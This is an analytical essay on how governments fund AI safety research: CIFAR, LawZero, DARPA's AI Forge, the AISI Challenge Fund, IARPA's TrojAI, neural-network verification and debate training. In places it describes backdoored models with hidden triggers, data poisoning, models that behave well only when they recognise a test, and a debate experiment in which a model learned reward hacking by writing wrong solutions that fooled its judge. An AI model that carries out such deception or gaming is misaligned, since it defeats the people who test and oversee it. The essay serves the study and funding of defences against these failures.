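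The call for the March 2026 awards was open only to projects led by social scientists or humanities scholars. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) lists the winners. Michael Inzlicht will run experiments to find out when a chatbot's show of empathy leads people to trust bad medical advice. Clemens Possnig, Elliot Creager and Rohit Lamba will use economic theory to let communities steer a model's behaviour. One of their techniques is quadratic voting, in which casting *n* votes on a question uses *n*² credits. Somebody with 100 credits can cast ten votes on one question or five on each of four. This lets people show how strongly they feel, but each extra vote on a question uses more credits than the one before.

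### C$300m for one organisation

In September 2026 Canada and Germany took a very different approach to building capacity by committing up to C$300m to LawZero (2026), the non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI. Yoon (2026), in *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?*, reported that Canada would contribute C$150m and Germany €100m. Canada's share is more than five times its agreement with CIFAR. The total is about six times the size of the Alignment Project, at the exchange rate Canada used when it joined that fund.

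*Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, justified the investment as "strengthening Canada's sovereign AI capacity". LawZero will use the money to hire researchers, obtain dedicated computing power from two Canadian data centre companies and open an office in Berlin, so Germany can also expect some of the jobs and expertise. Most of the money will probably go to machine learning researchers and their computers.

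The two governments may well be right to back LawZero. A team can't train large models with C$100,000, the amount Bengio received in CIFAR's first round for work on monitoring AI agents. But the decision weakens the claim that concern for capacity leads a government to spread its money, since the same concern can justify 24 small awards or one very large one. It also puts LawZero in an awkward position, because LawZero has said its non-profit structure keeps it "insulated from market and government pressures", and it will now depend heavily on two governments.

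Canada's AI strategy, published in June 2026, covers far more than safety. McLauchlan (2026), in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, reported that it includes C$50m for the safety institute, about 70 more AI Chairs and C$130m to turn AI research into businesses. The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) said the safety institute would expand its evaluations of AI models. Most of the new chairs may never work on safety, but they would add to the number of people who could.

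### Does this explain the range of disciplines?

The goal of building national capacity predicts some features of these programmes well. A government that wants stronger research at home should mostly pay people who work there, and NSF and CIFAR both do. It should also support many institutions, and the 20 Safe Learning-Enabled Systems projects had 17 lead universities in 15 states. This doesn't prove that the mandate had any influence, because America has many good engineering departments and panels that cared only about quality might have chosen a similar list.

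The range of disciplines is another matter.

| Programme | Limited to one country? | What the call said about fields | Main fields funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Yes, the US | Any system with learned components | Machine learning, control and verification |
| CIFAR Catalyst grants, 2025 | All the winners had Canadian posts | Fundamental and applied research on AI safety | Mostly computer science |
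| CIFAR Catalyst projects, 2026 | Yes, Canada | The lead researcher must be in the social sciences or humanities | Economics, psychology, political science and others |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | Yes, the UK | Open to every field | Computing, law, medicine, social science |
| Alignment Project | No | Separate questions for eleven research areas | Mathematics, economics, cognitive science and others |

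NSF's programme had a strict national rule and funded only computing and engineering, while the Alignment Project took applications from 42 countries, funded teams in eight and covered many more disciplines. This is the opposite of what one would expect if capacity goals broadened the range of disciplines. However, the two programmes differ in other ways. NSF's computing directorate ran its call and asked for precise safety guarantees that few economists or psychologists would know how to offer.

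CIFAR's two Catalyst rounds make a fairer comparison, because the funder, the country and the mandate stayed the same. All ten winning teams in 2025 included a Canada CIFAR AI Chair. In Davidson's list of the eight 2026 winners, only two teams have one. The obvious difference is that CIFAR had changed who could lead a project. Without a change like that, a funder that builds on national strengths will probably fund more of what the country already does well, which in Canada is machine learning.

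CIFAR gave capacity as one reason for the new rule. In its call, *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025), it hoped to build a Canadian community of social scientists and humanities scholars who work on AI safety, and offered to introduce them to computer scientists. But it also gave a reason based on the safety problem itself, arguing that the social sciences and humanities provide knowledge of institutions, moral reasoning and human behaviour that technical research lacks. None of the five criteria for scoring proposals was about capacity. The largest, worth 35%, was the research's potential impact on society, and another 10% depended on how many disciplines the team combined.

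CIFAR's AI grants, which aren't limited to safety, show how rules can spread money across institutions without requiring different disciplines. The University of Guelph says each team needs two leaders from different Canadian institutions who have never published together. One must be an AI Chair and the other can come from any field, so the rules almost guarantee new partnerships but allow both leaders to be computer scientists.

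Canada's money in the Alignment Project went to Canadians because Canada wanted to build its research capacity. The range of disciplines came instead from AISI's call, which CIFAR's *Fonds d'alignement* reproduces in French. AISI sorts the call's questions by discipline on the grounds that progress on alignment requires many kinds of tools and perspectives.

### The cost of building capacity

Someone who thinks alignment is urgent could object that a capacity programme spends too little on the hardest problems. Canada's record partly supports this objection. In 2025, its programme's co-directors said they would start with known and emerging risks, such as deepfakes and bias, before turning to the possibility that AI might threaten human survival (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*). By a generous count, about ten of the 24 awards concern alignment.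 The others cover subjects such as fake evidence and political persuasion, which matter but won't help anyone control a system more capable than its developers.

The awards are also small. A year's funding for one of the four Canadian Alignment Project teams is about £90,000, a fifth of the project's average grant. Small grants are a poor way to fund expensive research, and one-year grants may also be a poor way to build capacity, because a new postdoctoral researcher has to start looking for another job almost at once.

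Capacity goals only partly explain this. The co-directors chose the early focus on near-term risks, and they could have spent the same money training people to work on alignment.

The usual reply is that a field with few researchers can't grow unless somebody trains more. Alignment still has few researchers, so a government can't just hire a large experienced team. But training takes up the time of the few experts available. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has ten alignment researchers who each produce one useful result a year. If each spends 30% of their time for three years training one student, the country loses nine results. After that, the researchers and former students who have stayed in the field all do research full-time.

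| Students who stay | Researchers after three years | When the country has made up the lost results |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 20 | After just under four years |
| Five | 15 | After just under five years |
| One | 11 | After 12 years |

On these figures, training is a bad investment for a government that expects the important decisions about AI to come within three years. If those decisions are five or more years away, training is worthwhile even if half the students leave. The calculation excludes the students' wages and any results they produce while they learn.

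Retention is therefore important, and Canada was sensible to make it an expected result of the CIFAR agreement, but it will be difficult to achieve. Lowey pointed out that Amazon alone expected to spend about $25bn a quarter on capital projects in 2025, mostly on AI. At that rate it would spend the equivalent of CIFAR's C$27m in less than two hours. Catherine Régis, a co-director of the programme, accepted that the gap was a challenge but said it would widen if countries didn't invest in independent research.

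A national funder and an alignment researcher would also judge some departures differently. If a student trained in Toronto joins the safety team of an American AI company, Canada has lost capacity but alignment research has not. A government that cared only about solving alignment might do better to fund the best applicants anywhere, as the Alignment Project tried to do. But few governments will spend much taxpayer money on other countries' universities. Canada might have given the Alignment Project nothing if it couldn't have reserved its C$1m for Canadians.

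## The view that public money should stay with empirical machine learning

Some people would keep public money for alignment research in machine learning, although a government can build research capacity in any field. The systems that worry people are large trained models, so they argue that safety grants should go to those who already know how to train and test them. No public funder has defended the strong version of this view, in which economists and complexity theorists would get nothing. AI Forge, the programme that DARPA and NSF launched in June 2026, comes closest in practice.

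### Why experience with models might matter

A large model's behaviour comes out of training and often surprises its developers, so a researcher who reasons from general principles can easily start from a false assumption. One example is poisoned training data, where an attacker plants documents on the web in the hope that a developer will train on them. DARPA warns in its guide for AI Forge applicants that a "trivially small, constant number" of manipulated files can do the damage, though a statistician might well expect a bigger training set to dilute the poison. If 300 files can corrupt a model trained on a million documents, 300 may also corrupt one trained on a billion, where they make up only 0.00003% of the text. A defence that aimed to keep the poisoned share below 0.001% would let those 300 files through.

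Experiments also let researchers correct mistakes quickly. Suppose one in ten ideas for stopping the medical chatbot from giving false reassurance works, and a team can test an idea in a week. The team has a 99.5% chance of finding a fix within 50 weeks. A team that has to prove a theorem before each test, and so needs six months per idea, has a 19% chance of finding one in a year. These figures assume that the weekly test gives the right answer.

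Supporters of this view could also point to NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program. Applicants were free to study language models, but at most three of the 20 funded projects did. Researchers seem to have kept working on their usual problems. However, NSF asked for guarantees that are very hard to give for a language model, so the call for proposals may be as responsible for this as the applicants. The results that newcomers produce when funded are better evidence than either example.

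The case for AI Forge is milder. Matthew Marge, its program manager, told DARPA that the research he wants needs "both massive scale and deep, mission-driven work", which are hard to combine in a company or a university alone. On LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post, *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* passed on Marge's invitation to universities and called the project's groundwork "a crucial step to ensure alignment research gets deployed" in government and the armed forces. Both call for AI companies and machine learning researchers to work together on problems the government has chosen, and neither argues against funding other disciplines.

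### Where AI Forge's questions came from

In one sentence of America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, the White House told DARPA to lead a programme on "AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness", together with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, had already asked for the plan to make AI assurance and security a research priority, and had named DARPA among the agencies that could help.

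The plan had therefore fixed the programme's three themes before work on the specific problems began. In January 2026, eight frontier AI companies met defence and intelligence officials at a workshop to agree on those problems. DARPA also consulted the people who wrote the plan, but its account of the workshop mentions no academics. That June, DARPA published 15 challenges and asked universities what they could contribute.

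The table puts the challenges in plain words. The last column is a judgement from DARPA's descriptions, which seldom name a field outright.

| Theme | Challenge | Expertise needed beyond machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Find which internal mechanisms cause a decision | Little |
| Interpretability | Trace failures that build up over many steps, without seeing inside the model | Little |
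| Interpretability | Automate explanations and check that they are true | The study of users |
| Interpretability | Explain why an AI agent took a series of actions | Little |
| Interpretability | Evaluate AI that does science beyond human expertise | Chemistry, biology, materials science, space science |
| Control | Make models steerable | Little |
| Control | Track where a system's components came from | Cryptography, software security |
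| Control | Contain AI agents | Computer security |
| Control | Intervene while a system is running | Little |
| Control | Predict performance in the field from tests | Little |
| Robustness | Withstand poisoned training data | Little |
| Robustness | Defend against attackers who adapt | Computer security |
| Robustness | Keep a group of agents working when some are compromised | Security protocols, the design of incentives |
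| Robustness | Protect systems that go on learning in use | Little |
| Robustness | Measure robustness credibly | Cybersecurity testing |

The first challenge particularly suits experimenters. A researcher might notice that one pattern of activity inside the chatbot is strong whenever it reassures a patient. To find out whether the pattern causes the reassurance or merely accompanies it, the researcher can suppress the pattern and see if the reassurance stops. DARPA says many current methods only establish that a feature mattered, and it wants causal evidence that lets an operator predict what a model will do under stress.

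About half the challenges would benefit from another kind of expertise, most often computer security. Social science is nearly absent, even where the problem seems to call for it. DARPA wants automated explanations suited to different users, and fears that fluent but false explanations will make people trust a system too much. Psychologists in its own Explainable AI programme studied this kind of problem, but the description of the challenge doesn't mention them. DARPA also wants incentives that hold up when an adversary has taken over some of the agents in a group. This is close to the question about robust mechanisms that AISI put to economists, but DARPA doesn't mention economists.

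A narrow set of advisers can also miss important questions. DARPA's guide "takes the position" that for the armed forces the benefits of systems that keep learning in use outweigh the risks, and it asks researchers to stop enemies from corrupting these systems through the data they learn from. A lawyer or sociologist might have asked whether a weapon should keep learning after it has been certified, but applicants to AI Forge can only help make such a weapon safer.

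### Who can realistically apply

DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) gave universities three weeks, until 22 June, to register their interest. It asked for one response per university, signed off by a senior official such as the provost. Universities had to describe their past achievements in interpretability, control and robustness and rank the three by interest. They also had to list their partnerships with defence companies and say whether they had ever signed a government subcontract within 30 days. AISI, by contrast, had told applicants to the Alignment Project that people new to the subject were welcome.

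The rules that followed don't exclude other disciplines, but they make it hard for someone from outside machine learning to lead a project. Since a university may submit only one abstract per cycle, an economist would have to persuade the administration to pass over its machine learning group. Each team then has 12 months to produce something it can demonstrate, which leaves a newcomer little time to learn the field. An economist could more easily join somebody else's team. According to GovSignals, co-leaders may appear on any number of abstracts, including those of other universities, and don't have to commit a minimum amount of time. The project leader must give at least 20% of their time.

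The money is generous for university research. The first cycle's cap of $1.5m, which a team spends in a single year, is about two and a half times the Alignment Project's average grant. Computing is funded on top of that, with no fixed ceiling, and GovSignals tells applicants to estimate the chips and model credits they need but to leave cloud costs out of the main budget. This could remove much of the shortage of compute that usually holds academics back. Access to the models themselves is less certain, because GovSignals' answers to applicants don't promise access to any company's weights, and credits for querying a closed model would not be enough for the challenge on internal causes.

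### The second cycle

The forum that runs the programme has opened. In August 2026 GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. Neither DARPA nor GovSignals seems to have announced any awards from the first cycle, so nobody can yet judge the programme by its results.

For the second cycle, the sponsors cut the list to nine challenges and added a fourth theme, AI assurance. According to GovSignals, this theme has two challenges. One is to verify the scientific results of AI systems that exceed human expertise, which the first list had put under interpretability. The other is to maintain a defensible case for trusting a system as its mission and surroundings change. DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme had much the same aim for vehicles, so the new theme could attract researchers in formal methods and safety engineering.

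The control theme also has a new challenge on AI systems that do research and development on their own. This concerns AI companies as much as armies, and it brings the programme closer to what most alignment researchers worry about.

### The AISI Challenge Fund

Britain's AI Security Institute tried a looser version of the same approach with its £5m Challenge Fund, which opened on 5 March 2025. Business Wales' *Challenge Fund* lists four subjects: safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. Only societal resilience clearly points towards social science, though the Institute also welcomed proposals on other topics, according to its *Advancing AI safety and security through grant funding and collaborations*.

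AISI explained what it hoped to buy in the AI Security Institute's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*. On safeguards, it wanted better ways to prevent three things:

- misuse of models that a company hosts itself
- attacks by outsiders, who might poison a model's training data or hide instructions in a document it reads
- misuse of open-weight models.

Open-weight models are the hardest to protect. Once people can download a model, its developer can't monitor them or withdraw access, and they can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. But a proposed safeguard is easy to test, because another team can try to train it away. The case for funding experimenters is strongest for problems like this, where an attack either works or fails and a university team can find out which on its own chips.

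AISI asked for alignment work on debate and scalable oversight, much as it did in the Alignment Project a few months later. So even the fund's stated scope wasn't limited strictly to empirical machine learning.

*New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that more than a hundred applications arrived in the first three months. The budget would pay for 25 projects at the maximum of £200,000 each. AISI first planned to pay most grantees only after approving a final report, but it switched to monthly payments after hearing from potential applicants, because smaller organisations would have struggled to cover a year's salaries in advance. It also rewrote the fund's priority areas to match its own research agenda more closely.

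AISI does not appear to have published a list of the winners or their findings. The fund therefore shows what one government thought was worth buying from specialists, but provides little evidence of whether they delivered it.

### TrojAI and hidden triggers

The US intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, has funded much narrower machine learning research. In 2019 it invited proposals for TrojAI, a programme to detect models that somebody has secretly trained to misbehave when a particular trigger appears in their input. The standard example is a network that classifies road signs correctly, except that it labels a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit sign.

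Suppose an attacker has trained a medical chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose whenever a message contains a certain sequence of eight words. Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss this, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10³² possible sequences and a tester would have to hit on the right one by chance.

IARPA set a task with a clear right answer. The National Institute of Standards and Technology trained large sets of models, about half of them with a trigger for hidden behaviour, and research teams submitted software to identify which models had one. The tests began with image classifiers and moved on to language models. Teams mostly looked for signs of a trigger in a model's weights or searched for an input that would set off the hidden behaviour.

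This is empirical machine learning at its best, because a detector that doesn't work gets a bad score within days. But the evaluators planted the triggers themselves, and a real attacker may use a kind that nobody thought to include. The problem is also still unsolved. In 2026 DARPA put resilience to backdoors, another name for hidden triggers, first among AI Forge's robustness challenges. It judged that developers probably can't guarantee the integrity of internet-scale training data, and asked for ways to limit the harm from undetected poisoned files.

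### Will evidence from today's models last?

Critics of this view say that experiments on present models may reveal little about much stronger ones. AISI gave this as a reason for setting up the Alignment Project, warning that current methods "may not hold up tomorrow". It wrote in its explanation of the Challenge Fund that control methods "don't reliably scale past a certain level of AI capability", because the people who check an AI system's work eventually can't keep up with it.

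DARPA accepts part of the criticism. It says that results from today's benchmarks "do not credibly predict real-world performance", partly because a capable agent may realise that it is in a test. This problem could quickly get worse as models recognise more tests. For example, a hypothetical model might misbehave in 2% of real cases but never when it recognises a test. In 1,000 tests, researchers would expect to see about 20 failures if the model recognised none of the tests, but no failures if it recognised all of them.

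| Share of tests the model recognises | Expected failures in 1,000 tests | Chance of seeing no failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | Almost zero |
| 90% | 2 | 14% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

The model is equally dangerous in all three cases. The researchers who tested the weakest version would have been right to trust their method, but it would no longer be trustworthy two versions later. The fast feedback that makes experiments attractive would then mislead them.

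DARPA's remedy is better experiments, in which testers would suddenly change conditions and look for signs of deception instead of watching how an agent does on a fixed set of tasks. That should help for a while, but testers would have to stay ahead of each new model, and they may not know when they have fallen behind. Theory might not depend on a particular model's ability in this way, though it is just as uncertain whether anyone can prove anything useful about frontier models.

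How much the criticism matters depends on what a government is trying to achieve. An army that wants to use an AI agent next year needs evidence about that agent, which experimenters are best placed to provide. AI Forge, with its one-year projects and twice-yearly lists of challenges, is mostly a programme for such near-term needs. The criticism is far more serious for a fund meant to align systems that don't exist yet, and such a fund would be unwise to rely on experimenters alone.

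### Would companies do this work anyway?

AI companies employ many machine learning researchers and have strong reasons to stop their products from misbehaving. They also fund outside research. One of the 11 projects in the Frontier Model Forum's $5m round is Apollo Research's work on monitors that detect scheming by AI agents without access to the model's internals. This work is similar to AI Forge's challenge on tracing failures from the outside.

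A public grant adds little if a company would have done the work anyway. If there is a 70% chance that some company would do the same research as a $1.5m AI Forge project within the year, the government gets on average only $450,000 worth of new research. If the chance is 10%, it gets $1.35m worth. Research that companies are that unlikely to do could therefore be only a third as productive and still be an equally good use of the grant. This is a good argument for funding economics and complexity theory, even for someone who thinks most useful ideas will come from machine learning.

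The British government tried to deal with the problem through its selection criteria. According to *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, AISI would give priority to work "that would not be realised without this support". This is the right test, but it is hard to apply because every applicant has a reason to claim to pass it and few reviewers know what companies are planning.

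DARPA justifies AI Forge by arguing that industry neglects the problems it covers. National security, it argues, needs AI that can work in life-or-death situations, act faster than people can supervise, connect safely to old equipment and satisfy strict certifiers. DARPA says these problems remain "underfunded and under-explored" because they offer no quick commercial return.

That is convincing for some of the 15 challenges, since few commercial customers need an agent that can work with secret and unclassified files without leaking one into the other, or test results that a military certifier will accept. It is much less convincing for others. Companies lose customers when attackers hijack their chatbots, and they want to know when a model is behaving well only because it has recognised a test. The eight companies at the workshop also helped choose the challenges, which suggests they cared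 about the answers.

DARPA makes a better argument when it calls the work "pre-competitive", meaning that every company would benefit from the results and none would gain an edge by paying for them alone. Each company may then wait for the others to pay, even if all of them want the research. AI Forge's rules fit this reasoning. GovSignals says teams should release their work under a permissive open-source licence, so a rival company, a university or a foreign government could use it. A company that did the same research might keep it secret, so public money could buy something of value even when it duplicated private work.

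DARPA also hopes to draw in private money. It offers frontier companies the "brainpower of the nation's top university talent" and a chance to shape how the government verifies AI. Public grants would pay for the riskiest year of a project, and companies would then invest in whatever looked promising. If a company did invest, the grant might have started work that the company had been unwilling to start itself, or the company might have been planning the same research anyway, and outsiders could not tell which.

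## Whether theory and proof carry over to frontier models

Theorems in alignment theory are about simplified models. Public money for alignment theory is well spent only if its results also hold for large trained networks, or at least help researchers predict how those networks will behave.

Theorists make claims of very different strength. The strongest is that a proof can establish what an AI system will do in its environment. A weaker claim is an asymptotic guarantee, which covers only a training process with ample resources. The weakest is that theory helps experimenters decide what to look for. AISI's alignment team has chosen to pursue asymptotic guarantees, which *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) presented as a middle ground between full proof and pure experiment.

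### How large a network can anyone verify?

Researchers test their verification tools against each other in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest one. Each tool gets a network, a property to check and a time limit. It scores ten points for proving the property or finding a real counterexample, and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

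The best tools work out the range of values each part of the network can produce. Suppose a pixel's brightness is between 0.4 and 0.6, and a neuron doubles it and subtracts 1, so the result must be between −0.2 and 0.2. If the neuron then turns negative numbers into zero, as many do, its output is between 0 and 0.2. The tool carries these ranges through every layer. If the lowest possible score for "stop sign" is still above the highest possible score for every other label, the tool has proved that the network will recognise the sign.

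The ranges tend to get looser with each layer, so the tool often can't reach an answer. It then splits the problem into cases, for example one in which a neuron's input is negative and one in which it is positive. In the worst case, each neuron split this way doubles the number of cases, so 30 of them produce about a billion.

The overall winner, a tool called α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The table shows its results on three sets of these problems.

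| Networks | Parameters | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values don't change the label | Proved 18 of 18 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing every pixel value by up to 1/255 doesn't change the label | Proved 123 of 200 |
| Filters for chatbot messages | About 4,000 | Rewording a sentence doesn't change how the filter classifies it | Proved 418 and disproved 662 of 1,080 |

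Companies rarely publish the size of their frontier models, but one with a trillion parameters would be about 7,000 times the size of the image classifier and 13 million times the size of the transformers. The transformers are the more relevant comparison, because most language models share their design. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition. A false proof among the transformer results would be hard to spot, because the benchmark's designers had removed most of the cases with known counterexamples.

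The proven properties are also modest. One of the message filters concerns medical chatbots. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the tiny filter then classifies. The tool proves that the filter gives the same answer for every list within a box around the lists for some rewordings of a sentence. Nobody verified the language model, and a patient's wording may fall outside the box.

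*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a way to certify that GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, will predict the same next word when the numbers that represent its input change very slightly. With a safety factor of 1.5, the method issued some false certificates. A factor of 2 removed all the false ones that the researchers could find, but cut the share of samples certified at one setting from 54% to 40%. Because the safety factor comes from trial and error, the method is a very careful test rather than a proof.

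Tools will improve, but even with one that could handle a trillion parameters, researchers would still need a property worth proving. Proving that a model's answer stays the same after a tiny change to the input does not show that the answer is good medical advice.

### The dispute over world models and specifications

ARIA's original gatekeeper design avoids some of this difficulty because it verifies a specialised controller instead of a frontier model. But it relies on an accurate world model and specification, which critics think nobody can supply for the most serious dangers.

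Dalrymple and colleagues suggested, for example, that a machine that makes DNA could come with a proof that the risk from its products stays below a set limit. Proving this for an unfamiliar virus would require modeling what the virus does inside a human body. One of the most detailed simulations of a living cell, from 2022, covered 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium with a stripped-down genome. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compared asking for such a proof to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

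A perfect model would also need accurate data to start from. Google researchers' map of a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, took up 1.4 petabytes. Misinformation is hard to specify in the first place. A genuine photograph can mislead people if someone posts it with the wrong date, so a rule against false statements would allow it.

Proponents reply that engineers can design a machine that is easy to verify, instead of trying to verify an existing one. A DNA synthesizer, for example, could accept only sequences on an approved list. The proof would then involve comparing strings of letters, not simulating a body. But somebody would still have to judge whether a new vaccine was safe and add it to the list before the machine could make it.

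Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that scientists know the physical laws that govern everyday life, and that engineers already manage with approximate models. For example, a bridge designer can assume a load heavier than any likely traffic without knowing the weight of each lorry. This is a fair answer for power stations and aircraft. It is less reassuring against an intelligent opponent looking for the one case the designer left out, which is the situation they want to prepare for.

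A third reply is to turn the network into something easier to check. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, a proponent describes software that studies a network trained to add numbers and writes out its method as ordinary code. A verification tool then proves that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones not in the training data. The speaker calls this a toy example. Addition has a short, exact definition, and nobody knows whether a model's medical judgement could be written as code a person could read.

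The critic in *Formal Verification is Overrated* favors using AI to write verified software but doesn't think this can replace making general-purpose AI safe, because companies that used only verified tools would lose to those that didn't. The proponent responds that governments should outlaw artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, much as they ban the sale of untested drugs, which leaves a disagreement mostly about politics.

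The critics have the better case on biology and persuasion, and the proponents on software, where the system to be modelled is a computer that follows known rules. NASA's engineers used formal tools to look for design errors in a computer that helped to land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. In 2025 ARIA moved its programme towards software and cybersecurity, where proofs are most likely to hold.

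### Testing guarantees about training

A guarantee about training doesn't require a model of the human body, but it holds only if training behaves as the theory assumes. UK AISI therefore runs experiments to test whether its theory applies to real models.

The institute's best-developed guarantee concerns prover–estimator debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proves that this protocol can avoid the obfuscated arguments problem if arguments are stable enough that tiny errors do not matter. The result describes an equilibrium, where neither system could do better by changing only its own strategy, but does not guarantee that ordinary training will reach one.

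Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried it. They gave both roles to copies of a language model with one billion parameters and set them reading-comprehension questions about passages of up to several thousand words. In each round:

1. The prover split a claim about the right answer into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gave each one a probability.
3. The prover chose the claim on which it thought the estimator was most mistaken, and the process repeated until the claim was simple.
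4. A much stronger model, standing in for a human judge, decided whether that claim was true.

Training rewarded the estimator for accurate probabilities, and the prover for exposing inaccurate ones and reaching correct answers. In theory, honest play should win, but the models instead learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into strategies that conveyed nothing useful.

Guan and Hou blame a basic mismatch between the incentives and what this kind of training can learn, and say the failure isn't merely one of scale. Their experiment can't settle that, because the models were so weak that, before training, the estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability. The researchers also updated the prover only once every five iterations, or at most 20 times, so it had few chances to learn. On the other hand, the stronger model labelled the smaller claims as true or false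 during training, which is more help than anyone could give a system that knows more than its judges.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had more success with much stronger models and a simpler game. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics. A weaker model, Flash Lite, judged each solution without seeing the correct answer. In the ordinary version, the stronger model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model exploits mistakes in its scoring instead of doing the task. In the debate version, a second copy of the model critiqued each solution and earned more when the judge rejected the solution.

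| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weak judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers supplied | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between relying on a weak judge and knowing the answers. As training continued, accuracy stayed near its peak under debate and fell without it. This stability matters more than the two-point gain. A developer with no answer key couldn't tell when to stop training, so a method that doesn't deteriorate is much safer to use.

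The prediction held only after the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. The limit also stopped the critic from explaining complicated mistakes. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training probably leads to hacking the judge by default.

Two other studies help to explain when debate works. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found in tests on code and logic that a critic helped only if it was better at recognising correct answers than the judge was alone. That is mildly encouraging for superhuman systems, whose critics should easily meet this condition. If *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is right, experiments with AI judges may underestimate how well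 debate works with people. But training needs far more verdicts than people can provide, so companies will probably use AI judges anyway.

The assumption behind debate, that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, also has some support. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models argued most persuasively for positions they already held. But a model's beliefs can be false, and training it to win debates might teach it to argue equally well for any position.

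A related method, the prover–verifier game, trains a model to give answers that a weaker model can check. Researchers have tested it only on a small scale. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), one model solves school mathematics problems and another rewrites the solutions for a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters. A preliminary trial with a verifier a third of that size made the solutions only slightly easier to follow.

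These experiments support the idea that an opponent can help a weak judge, but not yet the stronger claim that honesty wins once training has converged. The theory is changing too. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that the guarantee for prover–estimator debate holds only on average, which allows the rare, deliberate failures in the 1 − ε example. It proposes a simpler protocol that handles the same stable arguments and should be easier to test.

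### Theory as a guide to experiments

Theory could be worth funding even if its guarantees never apply exactly. In a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Geoffrey Irving, by then at a new alignment organisation called Resolution, described three ways to study superintelligent AI before it exists. Researchers can experiment on the most capable current models, design small experiments that reproduce one expected difficulty, or write a mathematical model of the future system. He thinks companies rely too heavily on experiments with current models.

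Debate illustrates his point. People can argue for hours, but Irving says current models lose accuracy after a couple of exchanges. Elasky and colleagues likewise found that rebuttals made no difference to the verdict. Researchers can therefore learn little about a debate with a hundred exchanges by experimenting on today's models, whereas a theorist can analyse one on paper. However, Kenton and colleagues found that an extra round could make up for a weaker judge, so the limit isn't absolute.

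However, experiments revealed the best-known problem with debate. Beth Barnes's human debaters ran into obfuscated arguments, and theorists modelled them afterwards. Theory has also anticipated an experimental result. AISI's safety case sketch listed a biased judge as something that could ruin debate training, and a year later Google DeepMind's critic exploited such a bias. Experimenters already knew about reward hacking, so the prediction wasn't due to theory alone, but the sketch correctly identified the judge as the part of the method to watch.

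Irving accepts that the companies may be right. Machine learning researchers have decades of evidence that experiments work, so he wants the field to pursue both theory and experiments.

### What cheaper proofs change

In 2026 AI models solved several famous open problems in mathematics and wrote many of the proofs in a form that a computer could check. This weakens an old objection to theory, that good proofs take so many years of expert work that AI will have moved on before they are useful.

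Irving expects theory to speed up more than experimental work, because a computer can check proofs, which gives models a clear signal to learn from. AI is also already helping researchers build verification tools faster. Two researchers built Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It gave no wrong answers, while the winner gave one.

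But proof is only part of the work. In a hypothetical project, a theorist needs two months to turn an alignment problem into a precise statement, nine to prove it and three to test whether it applies to real models. If AI cuts the proof to a week, the project takes a little over five months instead of 14. Making the proof about 40 times as fast therefore makes the whole project less than three times as fast.

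The remaining months go to checking whether the theorist proved the right statement, which a proof checker can't do. For example, an AI system might prove that a filter never lets a medical chatbot recommend more than the safe dose per kilogram. If a clinic enters patients' weights in pounds, the filter will allow 2.2 times the safe dose, even though every step of the proof is correct.

Mistakes of this kind are harder to notice in alignment theory because the key terms have no agreed definitions. A theorem about debate might define the honest answer as the one a judge would reach after checking every step. An answer that reflects a prejudice shared by all judges would then count as honest. Machine checking catches other errors. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* credits the proof language Lean with exposing one author's incomplete understanding of earlier versions. But checking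 a proof in Lean doesn't show whether real arguments are stable.

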